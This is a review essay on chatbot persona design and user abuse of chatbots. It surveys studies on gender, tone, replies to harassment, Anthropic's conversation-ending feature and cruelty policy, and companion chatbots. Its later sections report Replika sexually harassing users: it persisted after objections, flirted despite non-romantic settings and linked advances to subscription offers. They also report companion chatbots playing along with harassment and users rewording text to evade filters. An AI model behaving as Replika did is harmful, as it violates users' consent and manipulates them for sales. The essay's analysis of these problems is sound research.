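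Companies have since moved away from female defaults. Amazon specified in its guidelines that Alexa has no gender, and in 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default, according to *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*. But the paper questions whether there is good evidence for these concerns. Companies don't publish people's conversations with their voice assistants, so outsiders can't tell how common insults are. The paper also warns that equating insults to Alexa with the harassment of women could trivialise what women experience.

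The Brazilian bank Bradesco said that its female assistant, BIA, received around 95,000 offensive and sexually harassing messages in 2020 (Beatrys and Peruzzo, 2025, *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?*). BIA launched in 2016 and had more than 800 million interactions by 2021, or roughly 160 million a year. At that average, about one interaction in 1,700 was offensive. The true rate for 2020 could be lower if use had grown by then, or higher if the bank's detector missed many messages. Bradesco had no male assistant for comparison, so the figure doesn't show how much of the abuse was due to BIA's gender.

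A female default could reinforce the idea that women are natural assistants even if every user were polite, so UNESCO's argument doesn't depend entirely on how many people abuse assistants. Whether insults to an assistant spread sexism may depend on who hears them. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* suggests that an insult is more likely to affect social norms when other people are present, because they may take it as normal behaviour or as a joke about real women. If so, a smart speaker in a family kitchen is a greater concern than a text assistant used alone.

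### Objections to gender-neutral design

Users often assign a gender to a neutral persona, so choosing one may not avoid these problems. People typically perceive ChatGPT as male, according to Bazazi and colleagues, but this can reverse when its ability to give emotional support is emphasised. Pinelli and colleagues found that people expected a chatbot with no gender to be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. Users of an assistant with a neutral name might therefore still imagine a man when they ask about car repairs and a woman when they ask about childcare.

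The order in which people meet characters can affect how they perceive an androgynous character's gender. Armando and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 48 people judged the gender of an androgynous medical assistant. When they rated male and female characters first, women saw the assistant as more feminine and men saw it as more masculine. When they rated the assistant first, the pattern reversed.

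People have also rated androgynous voice assistants poorly for usability, likeability and trust, according to Jung and Bozzon. They suggest that text chatbots may avoid this problem because voices trigger social reactions more easily, but they found only a handful of studies on androgynous text chatbots. Reina and colleagues say that supposedly neutral designs often have masculine features. In their experiment, non-binary participants rated all the faces, including the neutral ones, lower than men and women did. They recommend offering users a more diverse range of characters instead of searching for one that everyone finds neutral.

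These are good reasons to doubt that a neutral persona would please everyone, but they don't show that it would be sexually harassed as much as a female one. In the hypothetical company experiment, 9% of Emma's users made a sexual remark, compared with 3% of Daniel's. Suppose the company replaces both with a neutral persona that 30% of users imagine as a woman and 70% as a man. If users treat the persona according to the gender they imagine, 0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 3% = 4.8% of them should make a sexual remark, just over half of Emma's rate. The androgynous character in the Swedish study also fell between the other two in the amount of abuse it received, though the sample was too small to confirm the pattern.

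Jung and Bozzon suggest warm male personas as another option, which would challenge the stereotype that caring work belongs to women. Such a persona might also receive fewer sexual remarks than an equally warm female one. But only 40% of participants in the cooperation game expected a male partner to cooperate, so a company that chose a male persona would need to check that users still trusted it.

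## Choosing a tone and replies to insults and sexual remarks

A chatbot's tone shows in every message, including any it sends after making a mistake. A company can often change the tone by rewriting a few instructions, while keeping a persona that customers already know. The most direct experiment on tone and abuse used a single persona and varied only how it spoke while it mishandled a booking.

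### One persona with three tones

Brendel and colleagues ran this experiment in 2020, three years before they published their comparison of humanlike and neutral chatbots. They asked 169 people, almost all from Germany, to book a tyre change through a chatbot called Gerd Müller. Gerd had a photo of a male customer service employee and paused before each message as if typing. It first offered an appointment at 11 p.m. on a Sunday more than a year away. When the participant turned that down, Gerd asked them to suggest a better date, rejected their suggestion, and finally offered a sensible one.

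Each participant got one of three versions at random. The researchers took the tones from Karpman's "drama triangle", a 1968 model that describes abusive relationships in terms of a helper, a victim and a persecutor. The helpful Gerd was polite and positive and went straight to the next step. The apologetic Gerd kept apologizing and, even after making the booking, said it still made many mistakes. The blaming Gerd gave orders and treated the failed booking as the participant's fault.

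| | Helpful | Apologetic | Blaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the participant declined the first offer | Asked politely for another date | "I am terribly sorry for the inconvenience" | "Because you were unable to accept my first appointment offer" |
| Participants | 54 | 59 | 56 |
| Used abusive language | 0% | 17% | 38% |
| Frustration | 3.81 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
| Satisfaction with the service | 4.52 | 4.83 | 3.17 |
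| Perceived humanness | 3.96 | 4.26 | 2.79 |

The last three rows come from a questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards, with answers from 1 to 8.

Twenty-one people abused the blaming chatbot, ten abused the apologetic one and nobody abused the helpful one. All three had the same human name and photo, so a chatbot with these features can fail without being abused. Only 54 people used the helpful version, though, so its true rate of abuse could still be about 5%. The experiment also can't show whether a chatbot with the same helpful manner but no name or photo would have done just as well, because it didn't test one.

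Satisfaction scores would have been a poor guide to abuse. About one in six participants abused the apologetic chatbot, yet it scored slightly higher on satisfaction than the helpful one, though that difference could easily have been chance. A company that tested both and looked only at satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the helpful one.

Frustration did not differ significantly between the three groups, so Brendel and colleagues questioned how closely aggression follows from frustration. Participants may have been about equally annoyed by the absurd appointment but more willing to show it when the chatbot blamed them or grovelled. However, the groups were so small that the test could have missed an increase in frustration of as much as a point from the blaming chatbot. Participants also answered the questionnaire after Gerd had finally made the booking, when any extra irritation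 may have faded.

### How far to trust the tone experiment

The researchers counted sarcasm, irony and deliberate capital letters as abuse, along with insults, so the 38% can't be compared with rates from studies that count only insults and threats. Someone who is offered a tyre change at eleven on a Sunday night might reply sarcastically without wanting to degrade the chatbot. But the broad definition can't easily explain the gap between the versions, because the helpful chatbot made the same absurd offer and the researchers recorded no sarcasm towards it.

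Only one researcher identified the abuse. Even trained coders often disagree about what is abusive, as the ConvAbuse labels showed, so another coder might have reached different totals. Unless the researcher read only the participants' messages, the chatbot's lines would also have revealed which version each participant was using, and expectations about the blaming chatbot could have influenced borderline decisions.

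The difference between the helpful chatbot and the other two is hard to attribute to chance. The difference between the blaming and apologetic versions is less certain. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but counts of 21 out of 56 and 10 out of 59 give about 0.02. It is safer to conclude that both tones attracted abuse than to rank them.

The blaming chatbot's low score for humanness doesn't show that people abuse chatbots more when they seem less human. The scale asked whether the chatbot seemed competent, well thought out, appealing and polite, and whether it responded well. A rude chatbot would score badly on those questions however human it seemed.

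The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through personal networks and social media, and none of them needed a real appointment. A customer who needs winter tyres by Friday may be angrier than they were with all three versions.

The experiment also bears on the conflicting evidence about apologies in Zeng and colleagues' logs, where hostility was more common just after an apology but less common toward models that apologised often. In the experiment, the error was the same in every version, so it can't explain why the apologetic chatbot received more abuse than the helpful one. But the apologetic chatbot also used gloomy language and criticised itself, and any of the three could have led to the extra abuse, so a single apology followed by a correction might do no harm.

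*It seemed like an annoying woman* offers some support for that. In the study, a chatbot gave 127 people information about registering for exams. A warm version used "I" often and opened bad news with an apology. An assertive version reminded students of the rules, and an impersonal one avoided pronouns. Participants found the warm and assertive versions more humanlike than the impersonal one, but only the warm version more likable. Seven people complained that the assertive version was rude or harsh.

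These researchers found that a chatbot can seem more human without becoming more pleasant, though they did not measure abuse. An experiment that compares a "humanlike" chatbot with a plain one may therefore produce different results depending on whether the designers made the humanlike one warm or bossy.

### Ways to answer abuse

Even a well-judged tone won't prevent all abuse, so a designer also has to decide how the chatbot should respond to it. *#MeToo* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2018) sorts chatbots' replies to sexual harassment into 14 types. The table covers the main options, including some that this scheme leaves out. The examples of deflecting, joking, refusing and playing along are real replies from the paper's collection, and the others are invented.

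| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore | The chatbot gives no reply, or continues with the task |
| Deflect | "We were discussing you, not me." |
| Joke | Answering a request to talk dirty with "Dirt, grime" |
| Play along | "That's right, I am a woman bot." |
| Refuse | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." |
| Rebuke | "Please don't speak to me like that." |
| Empathise | "You've had to explain this three times, and that's annoying." |
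| Warn | "If the insults continue, I'll end this chat." |
| End the conversation | The chatbot closes the chat, so the user can't add to it |

A designer can combine these options, for example by having the chatbot refuse and then change the subject. The designer can also make the replies firmer if the abuse continues, as Silvervarg and colleagues did in the script for their virtual teaching characters. Companion chatbots commonly play along, but if a general assistant does so, users may think sexual remarks are welcome.

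Some of these replies make the chatbot seem more human. A chatbot that says an insult hurt it presents itself as having feelings, while one that closes the chat without comment does not. Choosing a reply therefore also means deciding how human the chatbot should seem while someone is mistreating it.

### How earlier assistants answered sexual harassment

Cercas Curry and Rieser started with 360,000 conversations between American customers and the researchers' own chatbot during a university competition. A keyword search suggested that about 4% contained sexually explicit messages. The researchers condensed a sample of these messages into 35 prompts of four kinds: questions about gender or sexuality, sexualised comments, sexualised insults, and sexual requests.

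They then put the prompts to commercial assistants (Alexa, Siri, Google's assistant and Microsoft's Cortana), older rule-based chatbots such as ELIZA, and systems that learned from conversation data. They also included chatbots designed for sexual conversation, as examples of what a general assistant should avoid. Altogether they collected 689 replies.

The commercial assistants mostly avoided the issue, often by giving no answer, offering search results or saying that they didn't understand. But they tended to answer questions about their gender directly, and Siri told most users off for sexualised insults. Rule-based chatbots often deflected. The systems that learned from data frequently replied with nonsense, and sometimes insulted the user in return or seemed to flirt.

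Bad training data did not fully explain the flirting. Cercas Curry and Rieser trained their own model on Reddit conversations from which they had filtered profanity, and it still gave suggestive replies, such as answering a crude question about its body with "How about you ask me?" The words are harmless, but they seem flirtatious after that question. A filter that checks only the chatbot's words would miss this, so designers have to check replies together with the messages that prompt them.

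These findings don't describe current assistants. The 2018 systems followed scripts or used much simpler language models, while today's assistants usually understand a sexual remark well enough to refuse it coherently. The study is more useful for its categories and as a record of how companies responded when their assistants could say little.

### Which replies observers prefer

In a follow-up study, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) used a larger collection of 600,000 conversations. Keyword searches found abuse, most of it sexually explicit, in about 5% of the collection. The researchers expanded their list to 109 prompts, gathered 2,441 replies and asked 472 online workers to rate them. They defined an appropriate reply as one acceptable in a work environment, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

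Polite refusal was rated highest, averaging 0.48, followed by no answer at 0.45. Jokes, rebukes and claims not to know all averaged between 0.42 and 0.43. Flirting and insulting the user were rated lowest, at about 0.34. These differences are modest given how much ratings for the same type of reply varied. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so the clear preference for refusing over flirting is more reliable than the exact order of the replies in between.

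The best reply depended on who was judging it and what the user had said:

- People aged 45 and over gave jokes their lowest rating, while people aged 25 to 34 ranked jokes second. These figures come from only 190 raters whose ages the researchers knew.
- A joke ranked second after a question about gender or sexuality, but eighth after a sexualised comment.
- Rebukes ranked third after sexualised insults and eighth after questions about gender or sexuality.
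- After a sexual request, avoiding a direct answer came first, just ahead of polite refusal.

This suggests that giving the same reply to every sexual message will often be wrong. Someone who asks an assistant whether it is a woman may just be curious, as De Grazia and colleagues' evaluators seem to have assumed. A rebuke would then treat an ordinary question as harassment.

Opinions on ignoring abuse are mixed. An informal reader poll in CMSWire's *How should a voicebot react to verbal abuse from a customer* asked whether the bot should object to the abuse, pretend not to understand and ask the customer to repeat it, or quietly end the call. Ending the call got the most votes, and more than 80% of respondents disliked pretending. Cercas Curry and Rieser's raters, by contrast, ranked no answer second. The two results are not directly comparable, because asking a customer to repeat abuse is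 arguably worse than silence. The poll's readers were also not a representative sample of customers.

When a team writes an assistant's replies by intuition, the persona could also depend on who is on the team. In a role-switching study, Zubicueta Portales and Fjeld asked people to play the chatbot and reply to simulated users who were angry, sad or afraid. Most men stayed neutral and concentrated on clarifying the problem or completing the task, while most women gave a wider range of replies and more often used empathy or reassurance.

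### Empathy, guilt and staged abuse

Observers can judge whether a reply seems appropriate, but not whether it would stop the person who sent the insult. Chin and colleagues came a little closer to testing that in experiments published in 2019 and 2020. They told participants to abuse three chatbots, one that avoided the abuse, one that responded with empathy and one that retaliated. Participants felt more guilt and less anger after talking to the empathetic chatbot, and rated it the most capable. They rated the avoidant chatbot the least competent and the least appropriate.

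The researchers measured guilt and shame because earlier work had linked these emotions to reduced aggression. That is a reasonable basis for a hypothesis, but the participants had no abusive impulse to restrain. Cercas Curry and Rieser objected that people who insult a chatbot on instruction are not genuine abusers, and noted that another team's similar pilot had produced unnatural conversations. A person who feels guilty about following an experimenter's orders may be quite unlike someone who enjoys insulting an assistant.

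A later experiment, *Voices that Care Differently* (Chin and Yi, 2022), compared two kinds of empathy in voice assistants. Other-oriented empathy roughly means attending to the user's feelings, while self-oriented empathy centres on the assistant's own. Ninety-eight people tried both. The other-oriented assistant produced the most positive responses overall, but about a third of participants preferred the self-oriented one. The pattern was the same whether the assistant had no face, a fixed expression or a changing one, and participants cared more about its words and voice than its face.

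This is helpful for persona design because an assistant can attend to a user's feelings without claiming to have any. It can say "That sounds frustrating", which is about the user, and avoid "that hurts me", which implies that a machine can be hurt. On this evidence, users also respond better to the first kind of reply.

### Replies tested on real users

The strongest evidence on replies comes from people who insulted a chatbot unprompted. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) studied a social chatbot that Alexa customers could start by saying "let's chat". Over three months in 2020, the researchers collected 13,276 conversations containing offensive remarks, more than half of which were sexual. After the first offensive remark, the chatbot picked one type of reply and kept to it for the rest of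 the conversation. The researchers counted how many users offended again.

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports an earlier test by the same Stanford group with nearly the same replies. The table gives the share of conversations in which the user offended again.

| Reply to the offensive remark | *Neural Generation Meets Real People* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to discuss it | 55% | 92% |
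| Decline and change the topic | 58% | 47% |
| Decline, using the user's name | 39% | 94% |
| Decline, using the name, and change the topic | 35% | 41% |
| Confront the user and change the topic | 57% | 47% |
| Empathise and change the topic | 46% | 43% |
| Ask why the user said it | 52% | 95% |
| Ask why, using the name | 64% | 95% |

In the later test, changing the topic halved the rate of repeat offences. Nearly everyone who was told only "I'd rather not talk about that" offended again on the next turn. Adding a question such as "who's your favorite musician?" gave users something else to discuss. Those who then behaved went on chatting for an average of more than 13 turns, so the change of topic did not work by driving people away.

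Many users repeated the abuse when asked why they had made the remark. Li and colleagues had hoped the question would lead users to reflect, but asking about an insult keeps the conversation on it.

The earlier test casts some doubt on the large benefit of changing the topic. In that test, 55% of users offended again after a plain refusal and 58% after a refusal with a change of topic. The results may differ because the two teams counted offences differently, or because the chatbots behaved differently on the turn after the refusal. Li and colleagues used a strict detector to trigger a reply and a looser one to count repeat offences, and about one in six of the looser detector's flags were false alarms. False alarms alone could not explain a gap as large as 92% against 47%, but because the tests disagree, the benefit might be much smaller with another chatbot.

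The tests agree better on other points. Confronting the user worked about as well as declining politely when both replies changed the topic. Empathy did somewhat better in each test, but its advantage in the later one was only 3.5 percentage points and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The moral tone of the reply seems to matter less than one would expect from the research on guilt.

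In both tests, rates were lowest when the chatbot used the person's name and changed the topic. In the later test, using a name without changing the topic made no useful difference. Using a name is meant to make people feel less anonymous and therefore act with more restraint. But the chatbot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves may be more cooperative to begin with.

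The empathetic replies in these tests were also rather odd. Li and colleagues give the example "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't." Here the chatbot sympathises with the user's wish to talk about sex and implies that it would like to join in. Acknowledging a customer's annoyance at a lost parcel is a very different kind of empathy, and its effect could be larger or smaller.

### Reducing abuse and objecting to it

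A low rate of repeat offences doesn't prove that a reply is good, because a reply that made every user end the conversation would have a rate of zero. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a review of safety problems in conversational systems, cautions against relying on this measure alone. The rate also doesn't capture people who insult a chatbot once and leave, and no reply can undo an insult already sent.

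Li and colleagues raised an ethical objection to their own best strategy, politely changing the topic, because it never told users that anything was wrong. Alexa had a female voice by default and most of the offensive remarks were sexual, so they worried that users might come to expect women to respond the same way. UNESCO criticised Siri on similar grounds. An experiment that counts only repeat offences in the same conversation can't show whether users' expectations of women change.

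A designer could have the chatbot object briefly and then change the topic. In both live tests, confronting the user before moving on worked about as well as politely declining, so an assistant could object to a sexual remark with little or no increase in further abuse. This seems better than silence for a chatbot with a woman's name or voice.

The evidence on rebukes without a change of topic is weaker. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite work by Gulz and colleagues, who found that telling users off did not reduce abuse of virtual characters in education, and a study by Munger, who found that it did reduce hate speech on Twitter. The results could conflict because a Twitter user may lose face in front of followers who see the rebuke, while a person alone with a chatbot has no audience. But the studies also involved different people and kinds of abuse.

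Current assistants have an advantage over the systems in these tests, which recognised offensive phrases and chose from prepared replies. An angry customer may combine an insult with a genuine complaint. A language model can answer the complaint, while a scripted chatbot that declined the topic would leave the problem unsolved and probably make the customer angrier. The Stanford chatbot separated complaints from insults in a simple way, by apologising when a remark was more critical than offensive. Changing the topic to music may suit a social chatbot, but a service assistant would more naturally return to the task, as the helpful Gerd did.

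### Letting Claude end a conversation

Some users persist however the chatbot replies. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, August 2025). The models are meant to do so only as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks. They are not meant to end a conversation with someone who may be about to harm themselves or another person.

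The user can't send new messages in a closed conversation but can start another one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they don't lose a long and valuable chat. The feature is therefore a mild sanction, since someone who wants to keep insulting Claude can open a new window in a few seconds.

Anthropic introduced the feature mainly for Claude's possible benefit, rather than to improve users' behavior. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning interests that matter for their own sake, and wanted to take precautions with few drawbacks in case it does. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it found that the model tended to avoid harmful tasks, showed "a pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and often ended such conversations in simulations when it could. The harmful requests included ones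 for sexual content involving children and for help with large-scale violence.

Many of the cases the feature targets are therefore harmful requests rather than insults or flirting. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never encounter it, even when discussing very controversial subjects. It is clearly not meant for a user who calls Claude useless after a coding error or makes one sexual remark.

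The announcement gives no figures for how often Claude ends conversations or what users do next. Closing a conversation stops the abuse in it almost by definition, so a study should count how many abusive messages the same user sends in later chats. Some users might take the closure as a sign that they had gone too far. Others might see it as a reward and try to trigger it again, as some of Jabberwacky's users enjoyed testing its limits.

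### The ban on sustained cruelty

Anthropic went further in October 2026 by adding a rule to its usage policy, to take effect in November. The rule prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models (Shanklin, 2026, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*). The company said it would apply the rule only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*).

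The ban is considerably narrower because it covers only cruelty that is repeated and has no purpose. Sood (2026) explains in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that it does not cover everyday frustration, criticism, disagreement or legitimate testing. A researcher who insults Claude hundreds of times to see how it responds has a purpose, and a customer who swears once is not being cruel repeatedly. Most of the abuse in the surveys and logs would probably still be allowed.

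Reports of the penalty differ. Sood reports that ending the conversation is the main form of enforcement and that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. In *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, CubicleZombie (2026) mentions possible account restrictions. Sood's report is more reliable, but the difference matters for deterrence because losing an account would be a far heavier penalty for a persistent abuser than losing one chat.

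The Slashdot summary describes the ban as a precaution, justified by uncertainty about AI consciousness even though there is no evidence that Claude can suffer. Critics object that the policy treats software as if it were a person, and Microsoft's AI chief rejects the case for protecting model welfare altogether. The objection matters for persona design because a rule against cruelty to an assistant implies that people might be able to be cruel to it, which could make the assistant seem more human to those who hear about the rule.

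If users respond to the ban as people did when Keijsers and colleagues told them that a robot could feel, more of them will say that abusing Claude is wrong, but what they type won't change much. That experiment had no rule or penalty, however, and the threat of losing a chat or an account may reduce abuse even if believing that a robot can feel does not.

If a few people send most of the abusive messages, even a narrow rule could remove a large share of them, but the news reports on the ban contain no data on its effect. A comparison of abuse before and after November 2026 would be hard to interpret because Anthropic also releases new models and attracts new users, and either could change the rate. A better test would be to remind a random half of users who send a hostile message of the rule, then count the hostile messages each person in both groups sends over the following month, including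 in new conversations.

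## Presenting a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner

A company can also make a chatbot seem more human by presenting it as a friend, girlfriend or mentor. Each of these social roles suggests someone who cares about the user and wants the relationship to continue. A role is a humanlike cue in its own right, because a company can give one to a chatbot that has no face and a plain tone.

The chatbot's role also changes what users may reasonably say to it. Sexual talk is an ordinary use of a chatbot sold for romance, so simply counting sexual messages can't show whether romantic personas attract more mistreatment.

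### When sexual talk is ordinary use

On Character.AI, users write chatbot characters and share them. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the site's most popular characters. Of those descriptions, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% involved unequal power and 22% involved violence or abuse. The character usually held the power, for example as the user's boss or kidnapper, and violence came more often from the character than from the user.

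A moderation tool would probably flag many of the resulting conversations as violent, even though the user is playing the victim in a story they chose. The descriptions show what the characters' creators wanted, not what users typed, but they still show that violent language on such a platform is weak evidence of hostility toward the chatbot. Most of the popular characters with a stated gender were male, so findings about sexual remarks to female assistants may not apply to them.

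Some people use chatbots much as they would use pornography. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analysed 23 posts by users who described compulsive sexual use. They were drawn partly by how easily they could generate exactly the content they wanted. Their motive was sexual satisfaction rather than curiosity about a chatbot's limits, though people who post about an addiction aren't typical users.

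Users of companion chatbots write much more about affection than about sex, at least in public. *Me and My Bot* found that companionship and romance each accounted for roughly six times as many Reddit posts as sexual role-play. But each post got only one label, so a post mainly about companionship counted as companionship even if it also described sex.

### Where use becomes boundary testing

To tell use from testing, a researcher needs to know the chatbot's role, who or what the user is attacking, and the limits the operator has set. The examples below are invented.

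| Behaviour | Ordinary use | Boundary testing |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | An adult acts out a kidnapping story that the product permits | A user keeps forcing sexual scenes on a chatbot with the role of a friend after it has declined |
| Degradation | Two characters insult each other in a story | A user steps out of the story to humiliate the chatbot itself |
| Age limits | An adult passes an age check and starts an erotic chat | A teenager lies about their age to get one |
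| Content limits | A user writes a love scene within the rules | A user disguises words to get a forbidden scene past a filter |

Replika lets users choose whether their companion is a friend, a mentor, a sibling or a romantic partner. The same proposition is ordinary use with a partner and a sexual advance with a sibling, so researchers can't tell the two apart from a log that omits this setting. Insults don't depend on the setting in the same way, because they still express contempt when the user has bought a romantic companion.

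Whether a message counts as probing can depend on the user's purpose, even when the product allows the content. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, describe a popular challenge in which Replika users gave their companion a virtual gun or knife to see how it would react. That purpose makes it probing, whereas a user who gives the chatbot the same knife in a pirate story is just playing.

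Evading a filter counts as testing even when the content is mild. Some Character.AI users complained that its filters had begun to block cuddling and kissing, and others asked on Reddit how to get around them. Someone who rewords a description of a kiss to get it past the filter is breaking a rule but is hardly abusing anyone. A company should therefore count evasion separately from coercion and degradation, or a stricter filter could make its users look more abusive.

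### Dialogues that users chose to share

*Illusions of Intimacy* examines a large but selective sample of conversations with companion chatbots, drawn from images posted between January 2022 and December 2023 to Reddit forums about apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. Of the 107,033 images collected, 39,554 contained screenshots of chatbot conversations. An AI model extracted the text from the screenshots and identified who wrote each message, with about 90% accuracy on a sample of 200. The conversations had a median length of five turns.

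The researchers then scored every turn with OpenAI's moderation tool. They looked for the first turn in which the user or the chatbot scored above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for sexual content, violence, harassment or self-harm. About 27% of the dialogues contained such a turn. From early 2023, sexual and violent language from users rose sharply, and harassment rose soon afterwards. Extreme language from the chatbots rose over the same period.

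The researchers had GPT-4.1 sort the chatbots' replies to users' extreme messages into five types, adapted from Cercas Curry and Rieser's scheme. The chatbots played along with about 60% to 70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. They refused or deflected less than 10% of the time, except when the user mentioned self-harm. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4.1's labels matched human judgement on only 61% of 100 sampled replies.

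When an adult has chosen a chatbot as a romantic partner, it is working as intended if it joins in a sexual scene. Playing along with harassment is more worrying, because it may teach the user that abuse is part of the relationship. The screenshots are too short to show whether users became more abusive as a result.

None of these figures is a rate for companion chatbots in general, because people share the conversations they think others will enjoy. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations contain something extreme. If users post one in five of those but one in 100 of the rest, the forum will receive four extreme conversations and about ten ordinary ones. Extreme conversations would then make up 29% of the posts but only 2% of all conversations.

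Forum users seem to reward such posts. When a chatbot's reply was scored as harmful, the most common theme in the comments was humour and entertainment. Some users may have tested their chatbots' boundaries just to get a funny screenshot to share.

The rise in early 2023 could also reflect a change in what people posted. Activity on the Character.AI forum had surged in late 2022, and newcomers may have differed in what they thought worth sharing. The researchers calculated rates per dialogue, so more posts alone wouldn't produce the rise, but a different mix of users or apps could.

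### Who started it

*Illusions of Intimacy* concludes that it is overwhelmingly users who start harmful dialogue. Its counts support this only for the first turn in each screenshot. The table shows how often users and chatbots first passed the threshold in that turn and in the first four turns combined.

| Content | Users, turn 1 | Chatbots, turn 1 | Users, turns 1–4 | Chatbots, turns 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
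| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Violent | 662 | 623 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Harassing | 827 | 679 | 1,947 | 2,339 |

Over four turns, the chatbots produced as much sexual content as the users, and more violent and harassing content. The chatbots also wrote about 20% more turns, which could explain much of that difference. The first turn in a screenshot is rarely the start of a relationship, and the user chose where to crop the image, so a chatbot could have made an advance just before the first turn shown.

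There is good reason to think that Replika sometimes sexually harassed its users. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied Google Play reviews of Replika written between September 2017 and October 2023. They started with 154,315 reviews, removed very short and long ones, and kept 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers confirmed that 800 of them did.

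In 177 of these reviews, users complained that Replika persisted with sexual behaviour, often after they had objected. In another 106, users described unwanted exchanges of photos, such as being sent a sexual image they hadn't asked for or being asked for a selfie. Some users had chosen a non-romantic role. One picked "brother" so that the chatbot wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. Even some who had paid for a romantic partner said it went further than they wanted.

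Some of the chatbot's advances looked like advertising. In 93 reviews, users described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. One user reported that by the seventh message, the chatbot had prompted them to view blurred lingerie pictures. If a user answers such a prompt with a sexual remark, someone who reads only the user's messages would count the remark as an advance and not see that the chatbot had solicited it.

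The reviews can't show how common this was. They come only from people unhappy enough to complain, and reviewers may have left out what they typed beforehand. Sexual harassment complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. The true share could have been somewhat higher, because the human readers checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged and would not have seen any complaints it missed.

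Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in screenshots from Replika's main Reddit forum. Of the 35,390 conversation excerpts they analysed, 1,678 (4.7%) contained sexual misconduct by the chatbot. This category mainly covered advances that continued after the user showed discomfort or asked the chatbot to stop. The forum and period overlap with those of *Illusions of Intimacy*, so the two samples aren't independent.

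Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's part in harmful exchanges by who started them:

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot starts | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| User starts | Facilitator | Enabler |

This scheme is more useful than a single harm score, but coders can apply it only to what a screenshot includes. If the screenshot shows only the last two messages, a user who swears at Replika or calls it a pervert might look like an abuser, even if they were trying to make it stop after it had ignored several refusals.

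Some users may have contributed to the advances that Replika made to others. By August 2021, Replika used a language model that its developers had adjusted based on user feedback. If many users had rewarded flirting, the model could have learned to flirt with people who wanted only a friend. To establish who started an exchange, a researcher would need the conversation from its beginning, the role the user had selected and any sales prompts. Even with those, the researcher couldn't tell what the model had learned from other users.

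### From social role to perceived mind

Presenting a chatbot as a companion may change how people treat it by changing what they think it is. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the first step, whether the presentation changes people's beliefs, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three videos of under five minutes. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions but were otherwise as similar as the researchers could make them. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

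| Capacities, rated from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities but not bodily ones. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. The effect also appeared in a second experiment with 604 people in August 2025.

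If people abuse a chatbot less when they think it can feel, this should help protect companion chatbots, but the emotional ratings were still close to the bottom of the scale. When Keijsers and colleagues told people that the toy robot Vector could think and feel, ratings of its mind rose about twice as much as these emotional ratings, relative to the length of the scale, yet people were no less condescending toward it. In the survey by Xi and colleagues, users who saw their chatbot as empathetic were more aggressive.

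The second experiment by Chen and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that the framing would greatly affect behaviour. Participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious language model. Those who had watched the companion video agreed with its answers 77% of the time, about the same as the other groups (74% to 76%). Among companion viewers, those who answered the questions before rating language models also gave them lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them first. A few minutes with a flawed system may therefore have weakened the impression the video made.

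But relying on a chatbot's answer is different from being kind or cruel to it. The videos also described language models in general and didn't give participants a companion to talk to. A chatbot that calls itself your friend every day might have a larger effect than one short video, or users might soon stop noticing the label.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or how participants thought the activity had affected their relationships.

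Among the 78 Replika users who finished the study, those who most wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (correlation 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with other people (0.52), usually for the better. The researchers proposed that wanting company leads people to see a chatbot as human, which increases its social effects.

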